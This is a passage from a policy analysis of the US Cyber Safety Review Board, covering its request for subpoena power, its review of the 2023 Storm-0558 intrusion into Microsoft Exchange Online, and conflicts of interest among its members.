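But the objection that the advice was familiar is strong. Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency, a member of the Board, wrote that the hackers had used "surprisingly low-cost and well-known techniques" against some of the world's best-defended companies (Joyce (2023), in *Cyber Safety Review Board’s examination of the Lapsus$ attacks*). If the techniques were well known, the interesting question is why these companies had not stopped them. The Board mentioned awkward technology and cost-cutting but did not follow any one company's decisions in detail. Its case study of the January 2022 attack through the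 support contractor is a single paragraph. An air-crash investigator would have asked who gave the contractor such access, what the client knew about the outsourcing firm's security and why nobody stopped the attack sooner. Examining two or three cases in that depth would have improved the report, if the companies had agreed to help.

Published selection criteria could cover both patterns and single incidents, so whether to publish them is a separate question. Herr wanted clear public criteria that the Board would revisit as technology changed, because he thought part of the NTSB's power came from choosing its own cases. In its October 2022 paper, the Board had advised against adding "bright line thresholds" and preferred to rely on the "reasonable discretion" of senior officials. It valued the flexibility to review anything from a break-in to a software flaw. The Log4j flaw supports this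 view, because a rule limiting the Board to break-ins would have excluded it.

When officials have discretion over which cases to review, outsiders cannot tell whether they had a good reason to pass one over, as they did with SolarWinds. The list of factors that CISA published in its FAQ did not solve this, because it let officials consider anything else they thought relevant. A better compromise would be to let officials choose but make them publish their reasons for taking a case or declining a major one. Strict thresholds would work especially badly for AI agent incidents, because several break-ins might each do too little damage to qualify for a review, yet together they could point to a common fault in how developers test their agents.

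## The request for subpoena power, October 2022 to January 2024

In October 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board gave the advice on its own future that President Biden's order required. It called the Log4j review a success. More than 80 companies had responded to its requests, and it thought none of its difficulties had seriously harmed the result. But some organizations had refused some or all of its requests, and it had too few staff. It asked Congress to establish it in law, fund it steadily and give it limited power to issue subpoenas. Only Congress could grant that power, because a federal body can't issue subpoenas unless a statute authorizes it.

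The Board was thinking mostly about harder cases in the future. It argued that it needed data from the companies involved in an incident, just as air-crash investigators need data from the crash site. It expected to use subpoenas rarely, and it attached a draft bill.

On April 19, 2023, Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas asked a Senate committee to pass a law authorizing the Board (Mitchell, 2023, *Mayorkas urges authorization of Cyber Safety Review Board*). The Board voted on April 24 to send its proposal to Congress (The Record, *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board*). In the House, Representative Eric Swalwell pressed CISA's director for details of the subpoena request (Mitchell, 2023, *Rep. Swalwell quizzes CISA chief on subpoena power request*).

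### The draft law

DHS's *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have kept the Board inside the department, with up to 20 members split almost evenly between federal officials and people from outside government. The secretary would have appointed every member and chosen one of the federal officials as chair. For the first time, the Board could have opened a review itself, by a two-thirds vote. The secretary would have had to assign it permanent staff, but the draft didn't specify a number of staff or a budget.

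The Board would have had to ask for information before issuing a subpoena. If the chair thought a response was inadequate, the federal members could vote on a subpoena, which would need the support of two-thirds of those voting. Members from outside government could recommend a subpoena and present supporting information, but could not join the deliberations or the vote. The federal members would consider whether they could get the information some other way, whether the recipient had had enough time to respond and how important the material was. They would also consider whether a subpoena would affect a criminal investigation, a regulator's work, foreign intelligence or diplomacy.

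A subpoena could go to the victims of an incident, the firms that had helped them respond, or anyone else the Board reasonably believed might have relevant information. If the recipient refused, the chair could ask the attorney general to sue, and a federal court could punish continued refusal as contempt. An electronic subpoena without a cryptographic signature would be invalid, a sensible precaution because the Lapsus$ hackers had obtained people's data with forged requests from the authorities.

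The draft exempted federal, state, local and tribal government bodies from subpoenas, along with their employees when acting officially. It also left in place the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when email and cloud companies may disclose their customers' data.

These powers were much weaker than the NTSB's. The Board could not have entered a company's premises, taken custody of evidence or controlled how anyone tested it. The draft let the Board use an existing law that requires communications and cloud providers to preserve records on request, but it placed no general duty on companies to keep evidence after an incident. A company could have lost or deleted useful records before the Board voted. That would be a serious gap in an AI agent incident, because the investigation would depend heavily on the developer's own records.

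### Did the Board need it?

On January 17, 2024, Senator Maggie Hassan asked three witnesses at a hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs what obstacles the Board had faced without subpoena power. None of them named a review that had suffered because someone refused to cooperate. They may not have known of one, since all three came from outside the Board and no one from DHS testified.

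Tarah Wheeler answered from her experience of responding to cyber incidents. She said a lawyer had once told her to shut up while she was frantically trying to stop a data leak. She also said that companies sanitize their public statements and that the real answers are often "about three layers deeper" than the information she believed the Board was getting.

The Board's first two reviews provide some better evidence. A subpoena might have brought in some of the Lapsus$ victims that did not take part. In the Log4j review, however, the most obvious unanswered question was how the flaw had leaked. The company that failed to answer was Chinese, so an American court would have had great difficulty enforcing a subpoena against it.

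Trey Herr told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that subpoenas are an ordinary tool in any investigation. He argued in his written statement that some of the most important cases would involve sensitive systems or flagrant negligence, which an organization would understandably want to hide. Without subpoena power, the Board would depend on the goodwill of the people with the most to lose. The Board had not yet published a review of such a case, so his argument does not depend on many companies having refused to cooperate so far.

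He also wanted the Board to be able to get information from branches of government that declined to cooperate. He broadly supported the draft law, but it would not have given the Board that power. The Board's job included reviewing break-ins at federal agencies, and those reviews would still have depended on the agencies' willingness to talk.

Supporters thought the threat of a subpoena would usually be enough. Robert Silvers, the Board's chair, said the NTSB "almost never uses" its subpoena power because companies cooperate anyway, The Record reported. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the 2021 order and later joined the Board, wrote after leaving government that having the power would probably make using it unnecessary (*What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, 2025).

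This is plausible, but the NTSB's experience does not prove it. Airlines and manufacturers have other reasons to cooperate, including the chance to take part in the investigation and a regulator that can ground their planes. Microsoft cooperated with the Board's third review without a subpoena, so publicity and a company's dependence on government customers may sometimes be enough to secure cooperation. Greene did not think the Board could count on every company to do the same.

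### The industry's objections

John Miller, speaking for the technology industry, told the senators that it was too early to give the Board subpoena power. CISA was still writing the rule to carry out the 2022 Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Miller wanted to know what information the government would receive under CIRCIA before deciding whether the Board needed more.

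CIRCIA already allows CISA to issue subpoenas to companies that do not comply. In a written statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Miller argued that the Board would therefore need no subpoena power of its own if it reviewed only the companies and incidents that CIRCIA covered. But in the same statement he called it premature to limit the Board in that way, because CISA had not yet defined which companies and incidents CIRCIA covered.

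In a more basic reply, Herr compared the information in a CIRCIA report to the label on a folder and the Board's work to the contents. A company that reports within the 72-hour limit may know that someone has broken in but have little idea why its defenses failed. The reports would help the Board find incidents to review but would rarely explain what caused them.

The advice to wait also looks worse in hindsight, because the rule was still unfinished in November 2026, when the Board had been without members for almost two years. CISA missed the rule's legal deadline, and a DHS shutdown caused further scheduling problems, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026).

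Miller also objected that subpoenas would damage CISA's relationship with business. CISA relies on companies to share information voluntarily, and most people saw the Board as part of CISA. He feared that companies would see the agency as an adversary. He suggested first offering them incentives to cooperate, and considering subpoenas only if those failed.

Greene's account gives this worry some support. In late 2024, the Board was reviewing Chinese break-ins at American phone companies while CISA was still helping the victims respond. Companies feared that CISA would pass what they told it to the Board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent a lot of time assuring them that it would not. He was astonished that some were more comfortable sharing embarrassing details with criminal investigators and intelligence agencies than with CISA.

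But the suspicion arose even though the Board had no subpoena power at the time. It came from the investigators' closeness to the agency that companies call for help. Greene proposed moving the Board's staff elsewhere, perhaps to the Office of the National Cyber Director, and telling companies that the Board had no special access to what they shared during an emergency. He also wanted the Board to have limited power to compel cooperation, possibly with the approval of appointed officials outside it. He addressed these proposals to the Trump administration, though Congress would probably have to pass a law to grant the power to compel.

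Miller was also concerned that about half the Board's members worked in the private sector, so a company might receive a subpoena from a body that included its competitors' employees. The draft kept these members out of the vote, but he thought there would still be an apparent conflict of interest.

A company would also care about who read its internal records, perhaps more than about who voted. The draft barred members from any matter in which their employer had a financial interest and made them sign nondisclosure agreements, but it did not generally prevent the private-sector members from seeing subpoenaed material. People could disagree about whether a rival had a "financial interest" in a particular review.

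Wheeler agreed with Miller more than their positions suggest. She told the senators that the Board as it stood "absolutely should not have subpoena power". Industry members who used it might appear to be attacking competitors, and companies might see its use by officials as indirect regulation. The draft's voting rule dealt only with the first problem. She proposed an independent civilian agency with full-time investigators, which would have subpoena power but seldom use it.

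Some of Miller's own members had similarly proposed that only federal employees carry out reviews, perhaps under a small board appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. That would remove the objection about competitors. Herr preferred a board with equal numbers of full-time and part-time members, because he thought senior experts might not leave their jobs to join.

Wheeler's condition is the safest of these, but it would have delayed subpoena power until Congress had created and funded a new agency. A smaller change would have allowed only full-time federal investigators, with no role in prosecution or regulation, to request and read subpoenaed records. They could have given the Board's members the facts they needed without showing them a competitor's files. This change would still have required a much larger staff than the Board had.

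### Protecting what companies hand over

If a company explains its mistakes to the Board, regulators and customers' lawyers may be able to use that explanation against it. Miller pointed out that the Securities and Exchange Commission had sued the software company SolarWinds and its head of security in October 2023. He took this as a sign that cyber incidents were creating significant new legal risks, and argued that companies would need protection to speak freely to the Board.

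DHS proposed to protect only what companies gave voluntarily, including anything they supplied in answer to a request. The public would not be able to obtain this material under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, or under similar state laws. Nobody could sue a company for handing it over. Courts and regulators could not accept the submission as evidence, and no government could regulate or penalize the company using information obtained only through the submission. The authorities could still use the material to pursue the hackers, and agencies could use it when writing general cybersecurity rules.

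A company that waited for a subpoena would get none of these guarantees, although the Board could still keep its material private where other laws allowed. Herr called this a clever incentive to volunteer. Miller wanted the same protection for everything the Board acquired, whether volunteered or subpoenaed. That would have removed most of the incentive, because a company could refuse to help until the Board voted without losing any legal protection.

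Still, the DHS draft weakened Herr's defense of subpoenas, which he had told the senators would be non-punitive and unconnected to law enforcement or regulation. Under the draft, regulators and people suing the company could have used what a subpoena produced if they could get hold of it, and FBI and Justice Department officials would have sat on the Board. An engineer forced to testify would have had good reason to say as little as possible, which would have defeated much of the purpose of a no-fault investigation.

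A better design would have barred regulators and plaintiffs from using testimony given to the Board, whether voluntary or compelled, while letting the Board publish compelled material more freely than voluntary material. Companies would still have had a reason to volunteer information, because more of it would have stayed private. Publication might have given opposing lawyers leads, but they would have had to find their own evidence.

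All these protections have drawbacks for the public. The drawback in lawsuits is limited because the draft did not shield a company's original emails and logs, which a customer suing over stolen data could still demand. But the customer could not use the Board's report as evidence in a suit for damages, and might never learn which records to ask for. A regulator that discovered negligence only through a voluntary submission would have to establish it from another source before acting.

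The greater loss is that outsiders could not check the Board's work. Journalists and researchers would not be able to request the evidence, the Board could meet in private, and the secretary could publish only parts of a report. In her statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Wheeler complained that Board members had told her they could not discuss a review even after it was over. The NTSB presents the facts first and then its analysis. She argued that if the Board leaves out facts, readers cannot tell whether its analysis is complete or what influenced it.

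For this reason, she wanted the Board to do without classified information, and Herr agreed that it should not hold any. He would have let the Board withhold business secrets only if it could explain its findings without them. This limit is reasonable because readers seldom need a company's source code or customer list, but they do need to know what failed, who knew about it and why nobody fixed it, even if the answer is embarrassing.

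### Why Congress did not act

The proposal did not become law, and in September 2025 Greene still described the Board as unable to compel cooperation. The most likely obstacle was Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, the senior Republican on the committee that held the hearing. He had used his position to block at least 11 cybersecurity bills and was usually the only senator voting no, according to *Cybersecurity Legislation Stymied By One Legislator* (Today's General Counsel, 2023). Senate rules let a single member effectively stop a bill from advancing.

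Paul objected to CISA's contacts with social media companies, which he regarded as censorship, and Federal Times (2023) described him as an opponent of expanding the agency's power. He would probably have had little reason to support a law strengthening a board that CISA staffed, but this is an inference from his record on other bills. The transcript of the January 2024 hearing does not list him among the senators present.

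Even the Board's supporters disagreed about what Congress should create, so Paul was probably not the only obstacle. Wheeler thought the existing Board should not have subpoena power, Herr would have granted it while redesigning the Board's membership, and Miller wanted to wait. Hassan had counted at least 14 other government bodies that reviewed cyber incidents, and she asked why this one deserved to become permanent. Herr replied that the Board could look for root causes without assigning blame and could choose its cases independently, though that independence was more something he wanted for the Board than something it already had.

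The hearing lasted just over an hour. Senator Josh Hawley spent his time questioning Miller about AI chatbots and suicide. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's Democratic chairman, ended by saying the committee would look at reforms and "perhaps" put some of the existing rules into law. He did not promise a bill or endorse subpoena power.

The prospects worsened after the November 2024 elections, when Paul was in line to chair the committee (Livesay, 2024, *Sen. Paul sees addressing censorship as key component of CISA oversight efforts*). By September 2025 he had called for abolishing CISA (Axios, 2025, *Rand Paul's last-minute demands push key cybersecurity law to the brink*). He was then in a dispute over renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats and which Miller had recommended as a model for the Board. Senior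 Trump appointees supported renewal, and Senate aides worried that Paul was confusing the law with the agency because both are abbreviated CISA. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators were asking Congress to renew the law for ten more years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

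## The third review: the Microsoft Exchange Online intrusion, August 2023 to April 2024

On August 11, 2023, the day after DHS released the Lapsus$ report, Secretary Mayorkas announced the Board's third case. Hackers linked to China had broken into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for US government departments and other customers. The case centered on a single company that held most of the evidence, and the Board had expected cases of this kind to be harder.

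Microsoft calls the hackers Storm-0558. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes them as a skilled espionage group active since about 2000. Google linked the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies.

### How one key opened so many mailboxes

When someone signs in to an online email account, the provider's identity system issues a token, a small piece of data. The mail service admits anyone with a valid token and does not ask for the password again. The identity system signs each token with a secret code, called a signing key, to prove that the token is genuine. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens in other people's names without their passwords.

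Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, such as Hotmail. Companies replace these keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft's system for business customers did this automatically, but staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and not often. In 2021 Microsoft linked a major cloud outage to the manual process and stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. The key still worked two years later, and Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

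A consumer key should not have opened business accounts. But in September 2018 Microsoft began publishing the details needed to check both kinds of key in one place, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains that the company's standard code for checking tokens confirmed that a signature was genuine, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. The mail system's developers assumed that the code checked both when they switched the system to the shared list in 2022.

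Together, the stolen key and this flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations. They used it selectively, getting into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Representative Don Bacon, a member of the House Taiwan Caucus. The hackers also read the email of State Department staff who were preparing the secretary of state's trip to Beijing.

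### How the State Department noticed

The State Department's security team, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in on June 15, 2023. The team had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that used a log of access to the department's mailboxes. Because the team knew which applications normally read the department's mail, it could look for any that didn't belong. The alert went off several times on June 16. It had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

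The State Department had that log because it had paid Microsoft extra for a premium government license, which few if any of the other victims had. The log also had to be analyzed, and the Board heard that few organizations did this in detail and that a small one would have found it difficult. The State Department's team had spent three years learning what unusual access to its mailboxes looked like.

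Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over employees' devices. On June 26 it realized that they were making their own tokens. In the Board's chronology, Microsoft canceled the stolen key on June 24, two days before it worked out that the hackers were using it. The Board does not explain this order of events.

### What the missing logs cost

Most victims could not find out for themselves what the hackers had read. Microsoft turned on the better logging for victims once it had identified them, but it had those records from earlier weeks only for customers who already had the premium license.

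The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft on June 23 that it had been hacked. Microsoft first dated the theft of data to June 21, but later supplied logs showing that the hackers had had access since June 6. Microsoft also had records from its internal monitoring, but gave the department only part of what it asked for, so the department could not fully assess the damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity. The centre also spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft's initial advice suggested that the hackers were stealing tokens from those devices.

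The start date of the intrusion is uncertain. Microsoft put it at May 15, about a month before the State Department's call, but the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, since logs were normally kept for only 30 days and evidence of earlier activity could have been lost. The first malicious activity Microsoft found came days after the hackers set up the servers they used for the operation. That timing gives some support to Microsoft's date, but it rules out earlier access only if Microsoft knew about all the hackers' servers.

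The most damaging gap was in older logs. Microsoft suspected that the hackers had stolen the key in 2021, but by the time it investigated in 2023, it no longer had logs that could confirm this.

The Board recommended that cloud companies record all access to their signing keys and keep those records for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterward. It suggested keeping some especially valuable logs for ten years or more. It also wanted customers to receive at least six months of logs showing all access to their business data, at no extra charge.

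Investigators of an AI agent incident would have the same problem if the developer had not kept the agent's activity log, the record of what the agent was told, what it did and what its tools returned.

### How the Board investigated

The Board interviewed 20 organizations, about half as many as for Lapsus$. They included Microsoft, the State and Commerce Departments, the FBI, British and Canadian cyber agencies, and several security companies. From November 2023, Microsoft gave the Board extensive briefings and written answers. Robert Silvers and Dmitri Alperovitch, who had become deputy chair, thanked the company for its full cooperation and believed it had answered every question as well as it could.

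The Board also asked other large cloud companies how they protected their identity systems. Wherever possible, Google used tokens that it recorded in a database, so it could spot a token it had not issued. Amazon gave each user separate keys and signed each request so the signature could authorize only that action. Oracle required every customer to have its own keys. Each technical control that the Board went on to recommend was already in use at one or more major companies, and the Board thought any of these controls would have helped to prevent, limit or detect the intrusion.

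This comparison was the best part of the Board's method. It is easy to say after any break-in that the victim should have done more, but the Board could point to competitors that had done more. However, its information about these three companies' controls came from their own briefings, and the report doesn't mention any testing. As Microsoft's rivals, the companies had an obvious interest in making their defenses sound good.

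The Board could not find out how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know. The company had drawn up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key and that the hackers had a quantum computer powerful enough to break its encryption. It assigned teams to work out whether each had happened, whether it could happen again and whether Microsoft would notice. The teams were still working nine months after the intrusion was discovered.

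Microsoft's preferred explanation for the theft of the key began with its 2020 purchase of Affirmed Networks, a telecommunications technology company. Microsoft believed that Storm-0558 had already hacked an engineer's device there. Microsoft then gave the engineer access to its corporate network, and in 2021 the hackers used that access to look for information about its identity systems. Microsoft had no direct evidence that they took the key then, but it suspected a connection because it knew of no other time the group had entered its network.

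The Board depended on Microsoft for other facts too. Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, so the totals of 22 organizations and 503 personal accounts come from Microsoft. The security company Wiz did a limited independent review and concluded that the key could have opened many applications besides email. Microsoft told the Board that, based on its logs and its tracking of the group, it was confident the hackers had used the key only for email.

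Microsoft had been less open during the emergency. It put off contacting CISA until it was more certain of the facts, and CISA contacted it first. By then, Microsoft had seen CISA trying to recreate the attack in a test account.

### The blog post

On September 6, 2023, less than a month after the Board received the case, Microsoft published a post stating that its technical investigation "has concluded". According to the post, the system that signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of what it was doing, known as a crash dump. Crash dumps should never contain a key, but a software error had left the key in this one, and Microsoft's scans had missed it. The file had then moved from the isolated signing system to the corporate network, where engineers could study the crash. Storm-0558 had later taken over the account of an engineer with access to the file.

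Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft and called this only the "most probable" way the hackers had obtained the key. But it presented the crash dump and its contents as findings. The press repeated the story. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported that the key had reached the corporate network "due to several Microsoft errors".

In fact, Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It realized this soon after publishing the post and told the Board in November 2023. It said it was considering an update but had not decided. Early in the review, it also told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked again in writing, Microsoft replied that describing its thinking about its public statements would reveal confidential discussions with its lawyers. On March 5, 2024, it promised an update "in the near future",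 and on March 12 it added a correction to the top of the original post, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

The correction acknowledged that Microsoft had not found the file. It also said that the software error affected whether a crash dump could leave the signing system, not whether the dump could contain the key. The post had implied that moving such files was standard practice, but the correction said that Microsoft's rules merely did not forbid it at the time. The company still thought it most likely that the key had escaped through operational errors and that the hackers had reached it through the engineer's account. Tom Uren was more skeptical, and called the crash dump theory only "theoretically possible" in *CSRB Lashes Microsoft's 'Cascade of Security Failures' + Supply Chain Compromises* (2024).

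When Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified to Congress in June 2024, Representative Clay Higgins asked him about the delay, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2024). Smith replied that this part of the Board's report had surprised him most and that he had asked his staff the same question. They told him that the theory of the cause had changed, but that the change gave no one information they could act on. Higgins said he did not accept the answer as "thoroughly honest".

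The Board was right to call the error material. Smith's staff had a point, since customers had no setting to change, but customers still had to decide whether to keep trusting Microsoft with their email. The original post described several faults and marked most of them as corrected, so a reader would naturally conclude that Microsoft had found and closed the hole. In fact, nobody knew how the key had got out, so nobody could be sure that the same route was closed or that the hackers had not taken other keys.

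Microsoft, which was cooperating voluntarily, privately told the Board the truth within about two months of publishing the blog post, but the public did not learn it for another four months. A subpoena would not have made much difference, because it can compel a company to produce evidence but not to correct a blog post, and courts generally protect confidential legal advice.

Two other measures might have helped. A publicity ban like the NTSB's would have kept Microsoft from publishing its own theory during the inquiry. The Board could also have issued a short interim statement in November. Microsoft might have been less candid afterward, but its customers would have known that the cause had not been found.

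### The verdict and the recommendations

DHS published the report on April 2, 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* (2024). The Board found that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

The review makes a strong case that the intrusion was preventable. If Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys, the 2016 key would have been useless by 2023. Without the validation flaw, the hackers could not have used that key to enter the State Department's accounts. If Microsoft had checked for tokens that its own systems could not have produced, it might have stopped the attack or noticed it without a customer's help.

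The finding about culture involves more inference. The Board based it partly on Microsoft's decisions to stop replacing keys and not to prioritize a system that would replace them automatically, and on its slowness to correct the post. The Board also cited a separate break-in by Russian intelligence, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024 and the Board had not investigated. The report doesn't say who decided to stop replacing the keys, whether anyone warned them of the danger, or why automation took so long. Those details would have shown whether culture was the problem and what Microsoft should change. The Log4j report left a similar gap around the earlier warnings.

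The Board made 25 recommendations. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* (2024), Smith counted four for Microsoft, 12 for all cloud companies and nine for the government or joint public-private work. The Board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reform with specific deadlines and to hold managers responsible for it. It suggested that they consider pausing new features until security had improved substantially. It also recommended that all cloud companies replace keys frequently and automatically, disclose flaws even when customers don't need to act, and promptly correct significant errors in their public statements.

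The board also recommended an unmistakable phone alert to warn people whose accounts had been hacked. Some victims had mistaken Microsoft's warnings for spam. Bacon received an email telling him to change his password and thought it looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. A month later, the FBI told him that hackers had been in his account.

The advice was much more specific than before, naming a company, its chief executive and particular engineering controls.

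### Was this still a no-fault investigation?

Security professionals broadly praised the report, according to TechTarget's *Infosec professionals praise CSRB report on Microsoft breach*. The newsletter cybersect objected in *CISA CSRB* that the Board had passed a political judgment. It argued that every hack "should never have happened" and results from failures, and that the number of failures needed for this one showed how many layers of defense Microsoft had. It added that an NTSB analysis "is never so judgmental" and that assigning blame is incompatible with studying what failed.

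*On the Cyber Safety Review Board* (Schneier on Security, 2024) made nearly the opposite complaint, calling the report "quite deferential to Microsoft" because it made a point of praising the company's cooperation. The essay also objected to the large number of anonymous sources, and argued that if the Board had promised anonymity in exchange for information, it should have explained this more clearly.

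Most of the report fits the no-fault model. An investigator who finds that an airline stopped inspecting a part has to say so, or the report will not prevent the next crash. The Board's findings about keys, token checks and logs serve the same purpose. The Board didn't name the employees who made the mistakes, propose a penalty or decide whether Microsoft had broken the law. The point cybersect makes about layers of defense is unconvincing, because none of those layers caught the hackers before the State Department did.

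Calling the culture of a whole company inadequate comes closer to blame. The Board had a reason to be blunt, because embarrassment was one of the few kinds of pressure it could apply. But Microsoft had voluntarily answered questions for months, and it received a verdict that its competitors and its customers' lawyers could quote. The next company asked for help would know that and might refuse. The Board could have reduced this risk by describing the important decisions in more detail and letting readers judge the culture themselves.

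### What Microsoft changed

Smith testified before the House Committee on Homeland Security on June 13, 2024. In his written testimony, he accepted responsibility for every issue in the report "without equivocation or hesitation" and said Microsoft was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. At the hearing he was more defensive. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) reports that he called it "probably a mistake" to let competitors' employees serve on the Board, although a committee member noted that they had been recused from this review. He also promised to give Congress timelines for carrying out the recommendations.

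Much of the work came under Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program. By June 2024 the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on it, according to Smith. They were moving signing keys into dedicated hardware and had made significant progress on replacing the keys automatically. In September 2024 Microsoft set up a security governance council and named 13 deputy security chiefs for different parts of the business, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

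The Board cannot take credit for all of this. Microsoft launched the initiative in November 2023, five months before the report. *Microsoft in damage control mode says it will prioritize security over AI* (2024) dates the start of free logging to July 2023, before the Board had the case, though Microsoft later committed to it as part of its response to the recommendations.

The Board's influence is clearest in executive pay. In June 2024 Microsoft's directors decided that one-third of the individual performance part of top executives' bonuses would depend on their security work, including progress on the Board's recommendations. Microsoft also made security part of every employee's performance review.

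It is less clear whether the changes lasted. Rob Joyce, a Board member who took part in the review, wrote in his account of it that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to fix old technology and improve basic security. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reported that phishing-resistant sign-in methods protected 99.97% of the combinations of users and devices at the company, and that it had removed 1.4 million unused applications. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as having reached their targets, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. These are the company's own figures, and they mostly measure work done rather than break-ins prevented.

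Tom Uren argued in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future* (February 2026) that the momentum had already gone. He thought Microsoft had taken security seriously only under government pressure, which had eased after the Trump administration got rid of the Board. Microsoft had just replaced its head of security, Charlie Bell, with Hayete Gallot from Google Cloud. Uren noted that the announcement focused on selling security products and didn't mention the importance of keeping Microsoft itself secure. A change of manager and the wording of an announcement are thin evidence of decline, and Microsoft's later figures suggest otherwise, but he was right that outside pressure had weakened.

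The Board had recommended that every year CISA ask the major cloud companies serving the government which of the recommended controls they used, and publish the results, including the name of any company that refused to answer. Those results could have helped to settle the matter.

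## Conflicts of interest and the SolarWinds review that did not happen, 2021 to 2024

In June 2024, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, objected to having competitors on the Board and warned that other companies might cooperate less than Microsoft had. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon was more worried about the Board's federal majority, which he doubted would hold government agencies responsible for their own failures. Both complaints appear in a 2024 investigation by the news organization ProPublica. DHS also chose the Board's cases and could keep an awkward subject away from the members altogether, a problem that changing the membership would not have solved.

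### Company employees on the Board

Seven people from outside government belonged to the Board during the Microsoft review, and four of them took part:

| Member | Employer | Role in the Microsoft review |
|---|---|---|
| Heather Adkins, deputy chair | Google | Withdrew |
| Dmitri Alperovitch | Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank | Acting deputy chair |
| Jerry Davis | Truist Bank | Took part |
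| Katie Moussouris | Luta Security | Did not take part |
| Chris Novak | Verizon | Took part |
| Tony Sager | Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit | Took part |
| Wendi Whitmore | Palo Alto Networks | Did not take part |

The Cyber Safety Review Board also listed eight officials as participants. They came from DHS, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Justice and Defense Departments, the White House budget office and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

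CISA's rule required members to recuse themselves from a review if it examined the products of their employer or a competitor, or if they had a financial interest in the subject. The Department of Homeland Security's *Cyber Safety Review Board Charter* (2023) also barred members from using what they learned to benefit their employers. It gave other examples of conflicts, such as seeking a government contract in the area under review.

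In the podcast interview *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024), Silvers, the Board's chair, said members had to disclose every asset, stock and source of income. Before each review, DHS's career ethics lawyers checked every member for conflicts. Adkins stepped aside from the Microsoft case because Google competes with Microsoft in several businesses. ProPublica reports that three private-sector members withdrew but names only Adkins. The other two must have been Moussouris and Whitmore, who are not listed among the participants but were on the Board until May 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Krebs, Luber added to Cyber Safety Review Board*.

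It is unclear how many people withdrew in all. A January 2024 draft of CISA's FAQ put the number at four, and the February version gave no number. ProPublica counted six, because it also included three officials, one from the FBI and two from the Office of the National Cyber Director. DHS would not say why these officials withdrew. One of them may have been Kemba Walden, an original Board member who had moved from Microsoft to the cyber director's office, according to the White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership* (2022).

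The two agencies sent substitutes, but nobody replaced the three private-sector members, so officials outnumbered outsiders eight to four, compared with eight to seven at the Board's launch. Recusal had reduced one kind of conflict but given more weight to the members Wyden distrusted.

The rules seem to have handled Google's obvious conflict properly. Other cases are harder to judge from outside. Alperovitch, who took Adkins's place, had co-founded CrowdStrike. That company competes with Microsoft in security software, and the Board consulted it for the review. DHS's lawyers found that he had no conflict, and he may have had no remaining stake in the company. But members disclosed their finances on a confidential form, so the public could not check the lawyers' finding.

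The Lapsus$ review also involved a possible conflict of interest, because it criticized how phone companies handled fraudulent SIM swaps while Novak of Verizon was on the Board. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council wrote in his statement to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the first voluntary recusals came later, in the Microsoft case. Novak may still have sat out the parts about phone companies, since the rules let members withdraw from only part of a review. Publishing each recusal and the reason for it would have taken little effort and settled such questions.

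### Officials judging their own agencies

Unlike the private-sector members, the federal members officially represented their employers. In the Microsoft review, CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency all briefed the Board and had a vote on its conclusions.

The charter did not clearly require officials to step aside when the Board examined their own agency. Under one clause, members were to avoid conflicts "related to any non-governmental entity". Another clause listed people who would be assessing themselves. That might include an official whose agency was under review, but the wording was not explicit.

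Government officials were useful members because the National Security Agency's representative helped the Board get intelligence, and senior officials could act on its recommendations. But Herr pointed out that officials might be reluctant to criticize their own agency if doing so could damage their position there.

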